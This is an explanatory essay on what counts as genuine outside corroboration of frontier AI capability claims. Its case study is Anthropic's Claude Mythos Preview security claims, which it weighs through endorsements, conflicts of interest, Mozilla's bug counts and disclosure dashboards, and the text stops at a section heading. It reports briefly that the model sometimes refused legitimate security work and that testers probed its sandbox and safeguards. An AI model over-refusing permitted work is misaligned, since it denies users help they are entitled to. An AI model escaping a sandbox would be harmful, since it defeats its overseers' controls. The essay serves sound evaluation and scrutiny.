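# What Counts as Genuine External Corroboration of a Frontier AI Capability Claim

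## What a capability claim says and how outside evidence bears on it

A capability claim states that an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do a certain thing, or can do it at a certain rate, cost or level of autonomy, or better than other models. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, make such claims when they launch a product. The developer usually knows far more about the model than anyone else, and it gains when people believe the claim. Customers, governments and rival laboratories therefore look for corroboration, meaning evidence from outside the developer that would probably be different if the claim were false. Praise from a business partner counts as corroboration only to the extent that the partner would have kept quiet about a weaker model.

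On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model with unusual skill in computer security. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), states that AI models can "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers use. According to the company, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, almost all of them without human steering. Anthropic warned that if such abilities spread, the effects on economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It did not release the model generally, but gave selected companies and software maintainers access under the name Project Glasswing.

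In a technical post the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, so Anthropic followed coordinated vulnerability disclosure, reporting each flaw privately to the software's maintainer and withholding the details until a fix was released or a deadline passed. They conceded that this "makes some of our claims difficult to verify". For some of the undisclosed findings, Anthropic published hash commitments, digital fingerprints that later show whether a document has changed. Otherwise, readers on launch day had a handful of worked examples and a total they could not check.

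Part of that total was an extrapolation. Contractors working for Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the rate of agreement held for the other reports, the company had over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. But Anthropic's procedure sent the most severe findings to human reviewers, so the 198 may not be representative of the rest.

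### The five parts of a claim

The sentence "this model can find and exploit serious flaws" combines claims about whether the model can do this at all, how often it succeeds, how much it does without human help, how it compares with alternatives, and what the consequences are. Evidence that settles one of these claims may have no bearing on the others.

An existence claim, that the model did something at least once, is the most modest kind, and a single confirmed case is enough to establish it. Anthropic's clearest example was a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let a remote attacker crash a machine. The maintainers had fixed it by launch day, so outsiders could inspect the public fix. Anthropic's team looked for unknown flaws because a model may remember the answer to a known one from its training data, and in a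 few tests on older flaws Mythos Preview did refer to published walkthroughs. The claim that the model had broken into every major web browser was also an existence claim, but none of those exploits (working attacks built on a flaw) had been patched yet, and outsiders had nothing to inspect.

Calculating a success rate also requires counting the failures. Anthropic ran its search on OpenBSD a thousand times for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Anthropic noted in its post that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Anthropic gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws. The model picked 40 as promising and wrote working exploits in more than half of its attempts on those. That result guarantees working exploits for only a little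 over 20 of the original 100 flaws.

The most striking result came from the Firefox browser, where Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it 181 times. In the accompanying system card, a technical report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic described the test as 250 trials, five from each of 50 starting points, on a stand-in for the browser that lacked its sandbox, the barrier that confines a compromised page. Almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, so the 181 successes are good evidence that the model could exploit those bugs reliably, but much weaker evidence that it could exploit a wide range of bugs. When Anthropic removed the two bugs and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models. Across its tests it used four distinct bugs, while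 Opus 4.6 used one.

A finished bug report does not show how much of the work people did. Checking a claim of autonomy requires a record of the session or a fresh run by somebody else. Carlini and colleagues used "fully autonomously" to mean that no human took part in finding or exploiting the flaw after the initial request. Mythos Preview met that standard with a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. An independent security company had already got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. People had still chosen Mythos Preview's targets and written the software around it, which assigned different files to different copies of the model and started with the files most likely to contain flaws. In some of the browser cases, the model found the components of an attack alone, and staff then worked with it to make the attack more serious. Someone who read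 "without any human steering" in the launch announcement could easily assume that people had helped less than they did.

A claim that other models cannot do the same requires a comparison under equal conditions. Two months after the launch, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), considering the exploiting and finding of flaws separately. For exploiting flaws, it combined about fifteen security benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index, which put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Records of high and critical vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage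 credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

Epoch AI also traced part of the public disagreement to people using the name "Mythos" for different models. Outsiders had tested two versions of Mythos Preview. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model at the time, in security skills, while the version that Glasswing participants received was much stronger.

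The consequences of a model's capabilities also depend on how fast maintainers patch, who else has similar tools, and how well the targets defend themselves. In external tests described in the system card, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert over ten hours, but the simulated networks lacked much of the defensive tooling found in real ones. The model failed another simulation, of an industrial control environment, and found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox. How these results translate into real break-ins has to be forecast. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to have the advantage in the long run, after a difficult transition in which attackers might lead. No test of a model can confirm that, because confirmation would require months or years of records on incidents and patching. Anthropic has meanwhile loosened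 its restrictions, and since October 2026 it has offered a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualify.

### Elicitation, and why a test gives a lower bound

All of these figures depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several companies, describes its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its testers reword prompts, adjust the settings that control how predictable the output is, train the model further on similar tasks, and try to get round the developer's safeguards. They also write scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use files and the internet or queries it repeatedly. Testers usually express the computing budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads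 and writes.

The token budget alone can change a result a great deal. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than published tests usually allow, and let them submit up to 999 answers in a single run. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added an average of 11.9 points. The gains varied widely around those averages. But on HealthBench, a test of clinical reasoning, a budget hundreds of times larger added only about 0.3 points.

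A larger token budget helps with security tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length, in human working time, of the longest security task that the best current models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

A test score is a lower bound on ability. A model that succeeds can do the task under those conditions, but a model that fails may have had too few tokens or a poor prompt rather than a lack of ability. Tests that are too easy also give only a lower bound. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in one of its security suites, so it could not use those tasks to find the limits of either model's ability.

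The bound holds only if the success is real and the test conditions are clear. AISI cautioned that elicitation can also overstate ability if testers refine their methods on the same tasks they later score, and it keeps the two sets of tasks separate. Feedback from an answer key can inflate scores too, because someone with a new problem has no such key. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not.

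Outsiders can confirm a developer's claim by getting the model to do the task, but their failure to do so may not refute it. The developer can reply that they prompted the model badly or stopped too soon, and may well be right. A developer can rule out that reply by stating in advance the budget, tools, number of attempts and feedback under which the claim should hold.

The asymmetry makes comparative claims harder to support. Opus 4.6's two successes in several hundred attempts are also only a lower bound on what Opus 4.6 can do. To show that other models cannot do something, a developer would need an upper bound on their ability, which tests do not provide. The nearest substitute is to try as hard to elicit the capability from a rival model as from one's own, and to publish the details so that the rival's developer can object.

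### Four kinds of backing

An endorsement is a public statement of support from an organisation that does not publish the test or data behind it. Readers can judge it only by the organisation's reputation.

An outside evaluator is a government institute, nonprofit or firm, separate from the developer, that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence. An access agreement sets the terms on which a developer lets outsiders use a model or see internal evidence, including payment, scope and rights to publish. The agreement matters because it affects what an evaluator can discover and report. It is not itself evidence, although companies sometimes present it that way ("we gave independent experts access"). AISI's report that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security exercises is stronger evidence if AISI would have been free to publish a much lower figure.

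Replication means getting a consistent result in a new test run by people independent of the original claimant. It bears most directly on rate and autonomy, because the new team sees its own failures and knows how much help it gave the AI.

An attestation is either a statement that an identifiable party signs and answers for, or a cryptographic proof that a stated computation took place. The first kind can establish who vouched for a result, and the second that a certain program ran. Even a flawless attestation does not guarantee that the test was well designed.

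### How far evidence should move belief

Probability theory has a rule for combining such evidence. It uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe belief in the claim before the new evidence, and the posterior odds describe belief after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

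Suppose a reader thinks a developer's claim has a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 0.25. A well-known company then endorses it. The company would have a 90% chance of endorsing the claim if it were true, and still a 60% chance if it were false, because it has had a good experience with the product or wants to keep its early access. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds to 0.375 and the probability to 0.375 / 1.375, or 27%. If the model instead passed an outside test that it had a 90% chance of passing if the claim were true and a 10% chance if it were false, the ratio would be 9. The odds would rise from 0.25 to 2.25, and the probability to 69%.

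| Evidence | Probability if claim is true | Probability if claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One endorsement | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Outside test, passed | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| Outside test, failed | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 3% |
| Ten independent endorsements | 35% | 0.6% | 58 | just over 93% |
| Ten endorsements resting on one briefing | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |

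The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for Mythos Preview. They would also differ for each part of the claim. For example, an endorsement from a company that patched a flaw on the model's advice may be strong evidence that the capability exists but almost no evidence about rivals.

The endorsement and the passed test are equally likely if the claim is true. They differ as evidence only because they are not equally likely if the claim is false, and readers of an announcement tend to skip that column. With these figures, a refusal to endorse would be quite informative, lowering belief in the claim to about 6%. But readers seldom learn of refusals, because the developer chooses which statements to print and companies rarely announce that they declined.

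Poor elicitation makes both a pass and a failure weaker evidence. If evaluators have a small token budget, a model with the claimed ability might pass only 60% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises belief in the claim to 60%. A failure leaves belief at 10%, compared with 3% for a test with a larger token budget.

The last two rows of the table depend on how independent the witnesses are. Ten endorsements multiply to 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, only if the companies would have decided independently had the claim been false. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), worked out how to combine endorsements that aren't independent. If X and Y both vouch for a claim, their joint likelihood ratio is the ratio for X alone multiplied by a second ratio, the probability that Y agrees with X when the claim is true divided by the probability that Y agrees with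 X when it is false. If Y is equally likely to agree with X either way, the second ratio is 1 and Y adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a witness a "non-discriminating reflector". Even someone who repeats X's opinion only 40% of the time is one, if that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false.

Ten companies that all attended the same briefing by the developer, and did no checking of their own, provide no more evidence than one. The briefing would have persuaded them whether or not it was accurate, so belief in the claim stays at 27% however many of them endorse it. Most real groups are somewhere between fully dependent and fully independent. Suppose that, after seeing the first company endorse the claim, each later company has a 95% chance of endorsing it if it is true and an 85% chance if it is false. All ten endorsements together then raise belief to about 50%. A single outside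 test with a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise it further.

Reliable witnesses may agree simply because they are right, so agreement alone doesn't show that one depends on the other. A second witness's agreement adds support if that witness could have avoided the first one's mistake. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second witness may have reached the conclusion by a separate route, such as a new experiment. Or the second witness may have started from the first one's reasons, looked for objections the first had missed, and found that the conclusion survived them. On the second account, an evaluator who critically reads a developer's internal evidence can add support without running a new test, provided the evaluator was able and willing to reject the conclusion.

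Shared data can also create dependence. Epoch AI took some of the scores in its index from AISI and public leaderboards, and others from Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on their own models. The index is more informative than any one of its benchmarks, but an error or a flattering choice of test conditions at Anthropic would have affected several of the benchmark scores at once.

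## Endorsements and reports from partner companies

Much of the early outside support for Anthropic's claim came from organisations that Anthropic had invited to use the model. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with eleven partners: Apple, the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. It also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to cover "substantial usage" during the preview, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It promised a public report within 90 days.

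On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the project, including many in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company estimated that a major attack on most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the harm an attack could cause is a sensible way to decide whom to protect, but it does not select for organisations able and willing to test the developer's claims.

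### What the partners stood to gain

Several launch partners owned part of Anthropic. Google held roughly 14% of the company, according to court documents cited by Fortune (2026), and in April, the month of the launch, it committed up to $40 billion more. In November 2025, Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4% when Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom bought shares in a private sale at the IPO price. *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), by the security blog flyingpenguin, a persistent critic of Anthropic, also lists Cisco as an investor and mentions reports that JPMorgan was in talks to underwrite the share offering.

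| Launch partner | Financial tie to Anthropic | Other interests |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Investor; resells Claude | Sells its own AI models |
| Google | Investor; resells Claude | Sells its own AI models and security products |
| Microsoft | Investor; resells Claude | Sells security products |
| Nvidia | Investor | Sells AI chips |
| Broadcom | Bought shares in November 2026 | Sells AI chips |
| Cisco | Investor, according to flyingpenguin | Sells security products |
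| JPMorganChase | Reportedly in talks to underwrite the share offering | Has its own systems to protect |
| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | No known stake | Sell security products |
| Linux Foundation | Channel for a $2.5 million donation | Supports open-source maintainers |
| Apple | No known stake | Has its own products to protect |

The free credits were a minor benefit for the largest partners. The $100 million in credits comes to $2 million each if shared equally among about 50 organisations. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $161 billion at the offering price, so a 1% change in Anthropic's value would change the value of that stake by about $1.6 billion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also keep a fee when customers buy Claude through their cloud services. These sales brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus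 that the three companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and warned of conflicts of interest.

Google and Amazon also compete with Anthropic, so praising Claude could lose them business. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the customers that Anthropic wants, and Amazon sells its Nova models. An endorsement from a company that only competed with Anthropic would therefore be strong evidence, but Google and Amazon also profit when Anthropic does well, and outsiders cannot easily tell which interest is stronger.

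The security companies' interests were mixed too. News of the model in March had pushed down cybersecurity firms' shares, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026), presumably because investors thought AI might replace some of their products. Joining the project let these firms present themselves as part of the defence, and customers who fear AI-driven attacks may spend more on security. Early access was also valuable because competitors outside the group lacked it. The legal scholar Madhavi Singh argues in *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic’s Project Glasswing and the ‘AI Avengers’* that such an exclusive group could break antitrust law.

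These interests make it more likely that a partner would have praised even a weaker model, so its praise provides less evidence for the capability claim. They don't show that any partner misrepresented its experience.

### Praise and relayed totals

Some partner statements contain no results. In a post by a member of its marketing staff, Spring (2026), *Oxide joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the computer maker Oxide announced on 28 July that it was joining Glasswing "today". Oxide's technology chief said in the post that the model was "so useful to us" because the company designs its whole system and can act quickly on whatever the model finds. The post reports no findings, and Oxide would probably have published much the same text however many flaws the model later found in its code, so the post is almost no evidence about the model's ability.

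Anthropic's most widely repeated figure is a total it compiled from its partners. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. It said that most partners had found hundreds each, and that several had told it they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. A total like this is more informative than praise because it could turn out to be wrong. But Anthropic did not break it down by partner, or say who had rated the severity or how many findings a person had confirmed. For its separate scan of open-source software, Anthropic did publish a dashboard showing how many findings had passed each stage of checking.

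Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites, was the only partner whose bug count Anthropic gave. Anthropic said Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, with a false-alarm rate that Cloudflare's team considered better than that of human testers. The 400 serious bugs are at most 4% of the 10,000. Cloudflare's own account, *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), was published four days earlier and contains neither bug count. Anthropic therefore relayed the 2,000 figure too, though Cloudflare could easily have objected if it was wrong.

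Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories and put other frontier models through the same harness, the software that assigns tasks to a model and checks its output. The other models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs", but they usually stopped before combining several small flaws into a working attack, a step Mythos Preview could complete. This supports Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws more than its claim about finding them. Epoch AI's later review of the public evidence also supported the claim about exploiting flaws more.

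Cloudflare also reported problems with Mythos Preview. The model sometimes refused legitimate security work, then agreed to the same work after an irrelevant change. A few of the patches it wrote fixed the original bug but broke something else. A company that only wanted to please Anthropic would have had little reason to publish these details, which makes the favourable parts of the account more credible. However, Cloudflare was also promoting its own products, arguing that the defences around an application matter more than fast patching and that its products provide such defences. Its follow-up post, *Defend against frontier cyber models*, presents the company's own architecture as the example to follow.

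### Mozilla's 271 flaws

The best-documented count of vulnerabilities came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla was not a launch partner but had been working with Anthropic since February. On 21 April it announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla judged the model "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers, and said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found.

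Mozilla's security advisory for the same release, Mozilla (2026), seemed to contradict this. It had 41 entries, each with its own CVE record in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and only three credited Anthropic's researchers "using Claude". The trade publication SecurityWeek, in *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*, suggested that many of the 271 were probably less serious bugs.

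*Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers* (2026), a post on the blog flyingpenguin, made a more detailed case against the number. In February, Mozilla had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and the advisory for that release credited exactly 22 to Anthropic. In April, Mozilla announced 90 times as many vulnerabilities as its advisory credited to Anthropic. The post considered whether the missing bugs were inside three grouped entries, each covering many memory-safety bugs, but rejected this because those entries named Mozilla's engineers and testing team and nobody from Anthropic. It concluded that Mozilla might have counted unreviewed reports, harmless defects or repeated instances of one bug.

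About two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla answered in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mozilla gives each bug reported by outsiders its own entry and credits them, but groups the bugs its own staff find. Mozilla's engineers had run Mythos Preview themselves, so those bugs went into the grouped entries under the engineers' names. The three entries that credited Anthropic were for bugs that Anthropic's researchers had reported a couple of months earlier, and were separate from the 271.

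Mozilla's numbers are consistent with this explanation. The three grouped entries covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in total. The 45 beyond the 271 came from Mozilla's other work, which included manual inspection, other models and fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of unusual input to make it fail). Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases: the 271, another 111 that its staff had found, and 41 that outsiders had reported. It had typically fixed 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

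Mozilla also rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. So two-thirds were serious by Mozilla's own standard, contrary to SecurityWeek's guess. Mozilla made twelve bug reports public earlier than it normally would. Several described ways to escape the browser's sandbox, a type of flaw that flyingpenguin had noted was missing from the bugs credited to Anthropic. Mozilla did not say which model found each of the twelve.

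The explanation resolves the apparent contradiction, because the three are bugs that Anthropic reported and the 271 are bugs that Mozilla found with Anthropic's model. In June flyingpenguin still wrote, wrongly, that the 271 "reconciles to roughly three". Its complaint was reasonable in April, though, because a reader who had only the announcement and the advisory could not have reconciled the two figures.

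Mozilla's count is good evidence that Mythos Preview can find real flaws in large numbers. Mozilla knows its own code, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Few organisations would put that much work into bugs that weren't real. By publishing the count, Mozilla also made the awkward admission that its browser had contained 271 security flaws.

The count is weaker evidence that the model is better than its predecessors. Anthropic pointed out that 271 was over ten times the number that Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148, but the searches differed in more than the model. Anthropic's researchers had sent Mozilla the February bugs, and Mozilla then built its own harness, which ran many copies of a model in parallel on different files. Mozilla attributed the improvement to better models and to its own improved techniques, and it had found "an impressive amount" of unknown flaws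 with Opus 4.6 in the same harness. A fair comparison would run both models in that harness on the same code with the same budget, but Mozilla did not publish one.

The count of 271 bugs also does not measure how many attacks the model could have carried out. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity based on how the program crashes and generally does not build an exploit to check. An attacker usually needs several such bugs to take over the browser.

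### Withheld details

The security expert Bruce Schneier reacted very differently to Mozilla's count and to Anthropic's total. In April, in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), he called Mozilla's figure "an extraordinary number". On 8 June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the reported flaws, and wrote that there was "something fishy about the data". His main objection was that Anthropic refused to release details and told people to trust it.

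The two posts are compatible because in April Schneier was responding to an organisation that had fixed the bugs in its own product, and in June to a developer's summary of work that readers could not inspect. But as a commenter on his blog pointed out, without the missing data Schneier could not know that the claim about other models was false either.

In the May update, Anthropic explained that coordinated disclosure still kept it from describing its partners' findings in full. By convention, researchers wait 90 days after discovering a vulnerability before publishing details, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, and only six weeks had passed since the launch. Anthropic gave examples and totals instead, and promised much more detail once the patches were widely used.

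This is a good reason to withhold the location and nature of each flaw, but a weaker reason to withhold how many findings people had checked, how many were false alarms and who had assigned the severity ratings. Mozilla published its count by severity and by method of discovery without giving attackers much help. Some partners may have been unwilling to reveal how many unpatched flaws they had, but Anthropic could have combined the partners' figures and reported the proportion of findings that people had confirmed.

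### The argument from self-interest

Supporters of Anthropic's claim can argue that the company had no motive to exaggerate, because calling its own product dangerous invites regulation and refusing to release it generally means giving up sales. US courts use similar reasoning. Under Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court may admit an out-of-court statement by someone who cannot testify if it was so contrary to that person's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

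The argument depends on whether the statement was against Anthropic's interest. For a security model, danger and ability are nearly the same thing, so a model that is too dangerous to release because it can break into most software is also one that many companies would pay to use. According to flyingpenguin, the price of Mythos after the preview was about five times that of Anthropic's public Opus model. Flyingpenguin also cites a *Financial Times* column, headlined "scarcity sells", that compared Mythos to a Birkin bag.

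Critics also pointed to the timing. Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* that Anthropic filed confidentially for its share offering on 1 June. The company expanded Glasswing the next day. A company about to sell shares benefits from a reputation for having the most powerful model. The dates alone are weak evidence of a marketing plan, since a company that sincerely wanted to protect more organisations could have followed the same schedule.

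Suppose a developer with a dangerous model has an 80% chance of announcing the danger and restricting access. If a developer with an ordinary model would do so only 10% of the time, because it would lose sales, the likelihood ratio is 8, and an initial 20% probability that the model is dangerous rises to 67%. If scarcity attracts enough customers and investors that the developer with the ordinary model would do so 50% of the time, the ratio is 1.6 and the probability rises only to 29%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the argument depends almost entirely on how much a false warning would cost the developer.

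Some of Anthropic's other statements were more clearly against its interest. It admitted at launch that outsiders would find some of its claims hard to verify. In June it predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A company using scarcity to sell its model would want customers to expect the scarcity to last, although a short lead can also give them a reason to hurry. Anthropic also acknowledged in May that many generally available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, a concession on the point that Schneier disputed.

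### What endorsement law requires

US law addresses part of the problem of interested witnesses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Its *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising*, last revised in 2023, require clear disclosure of any connection between an endorser and a seller that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement and that the audience would not expect. Such material connections include payments, business relationships, free or discounted products, and early access to a product. Free credits, early access to an unreleased model, and a large shareholding all fit that description closely.

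The guides also require an endorsement to reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience. An advertiser may not use an endorsement to make a claim that it could not itself support. If an advertisement presents someone as an expert, that person must have examined or tested the product as thoroughly as experts in the field normally would.

It is uncertain how far the guides apply to Project Glasswing. They concern advertising and focus on what consumers would believe, while Anthropic addressed its launch announcement largely to companies and governments and did not offer the model for general sale. In the body of the announcement, Anthropic disclosed the credits and listed the cloud services that would sell access, but did not mention that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were investors. Financial journalists knew this, but many other readers probably did not.

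An advertiser could comply fully with the guides and still leave readers without most of what they need to judge a capability claim. It must have support for its claims but need not publish it. An expert endorser must have tested the product but need not release the results or report how often it failed. If an advertiser asks twenty companies for a statement and prints only the eleven favourable ones, it does not have to mention the other nine.

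## Bugs confirmed by the people who maintain the software

Anthropic also ran its models on more than a thousand open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers with no stake in the company. A maintainer who receives a report has to decide whether the flaw is real, and confirming it means more work for them, so their confirmation is harder to get than a partner's praise. Many of the fixes are public.

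### From a finding to a public record

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure starts with a finding that nobody has checked. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls this a candidate and defines it as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced. A reviewer tries to reproduce the problem on a copy of the software, judges how serious it is and checks whether a fix already exists. If the reviewer confirms the flaw, they write a private report for the maintainer, with steps for triggering it and sometimes a suggested patch.

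The maintainer may accept the report as a vulnerability, treat it as an ordinary bug, reject it, or reply that somebody else reported the flaw first. After accepting a report, the maintainer writes a patch and releases it. The flaw may also get a CVE record or a GitHub advisory, though some maintainers release the fix without any advisory. The finder publishes the full details once users have had time to install the fix.

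Deadlines stop a maintainer from putting off a report indefinitely. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the current 90-day deadline to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, starting with reports sent on 1 January 2027. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that the deadline is being shortened because AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. If Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer.

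The Oracle engineer Alan Coopersmith (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that "disclosed" in Anthropic's figures means Anthropic has told the maintainer about a bug that the public may still not know about.

### What a maintainer's acceptance proves

Maintainers know their own code, can run the reproduction steps themselves and gain nothing by flattering Anthropic, so they seldom accept a false report, though they sometimes reject a real flaw. Suppose a maintainer accepts 80% of reports of real flaws and 2% of false reports. The likelihood ratio is then 40, so acceptance raises a reader's belief that a particular flaw exists from 50% to 98%.

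Acceptance by maintainers is much weaker evidence for the other parts of a capability claim. A patch doesn't show how many attempts the model needed or how much people helped. It may not even show which model found the flaw, because Anthropic's totals combine Mythos Preview with its other Claude models.

A patch also cannot show that other models would have missed the flaw. In one case, the security company AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it, according to *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026). Patrick Garrity works at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, and has followed Project Glasswing since its launch.

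Public credits are an incomplete list of findings, so a small number of them is weak evidence against Anthropic's claim. A week after the launch, Garrity (2026) searched the CVE catalogue and found 75 records containing the word "Anthropic". Thirty-five concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in other companies' connections to them. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or an outside firm working with them, and 28 of those were for Firefox flaws. Only one record, for the FreeBSD flaw, was explicitly tied to Glasswing. But most of the flaws were still secret, and Garrity noted that the organisations that issue CVE records fill in the credits inconsistently. Mozilla, for instance, had credited its own engineers for the bugs they found with Mythos Preview.

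### The counts from May to November

The public dashboard Anthropic opened in May covers far more findings than the 198 reviewed at launch. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
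| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The stages do not form a funnel in which each number is part of the one above. Of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported by November, 1,862 had gone through a reviewing firm. Anthropic sent the other 3,225, nearly two-thirds of the total, straight to maintainers without an independent check. Some of those maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and Anthropic warns that the 3,225 may include false positives. The firms had also confirmed over 4,000 findings that Anthropic had not reported through them.

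"Acknowledged" also sounds stronger than it is. It means only that the maintainer has responded to the report, even if only to reject the finding. The headline totals don't include the number of rejections, which would be one of the most useful figures because it would show how often the people who know the code disagree with the firms.

The dashboard also lists 733 advisories, made up of 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories. This is more than the number of patched flaws, partly because one flaw can have both.

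Patches are better evidence than acknowledgements, but they arrive slowly. The 90-day period for everything reported by 22 May had ended by 20 August. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard counted 421 patches in early September. Even if all of them fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about three-quarters of those reports still had no known patch. The true unpatched share may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers release quietly, and it later found that many of its reports were duplicates.

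Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Their lack of time is an ordinary explanation for the low rate of patching that Bruce Schneier had found suspicious in June. A missing patch is therefore weak evidence that a reported flaw is false. But most of the reported flaws still lack a patch, which would be the best available evidence that they are real.

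### The reviewing firms and the meaning of "valid"

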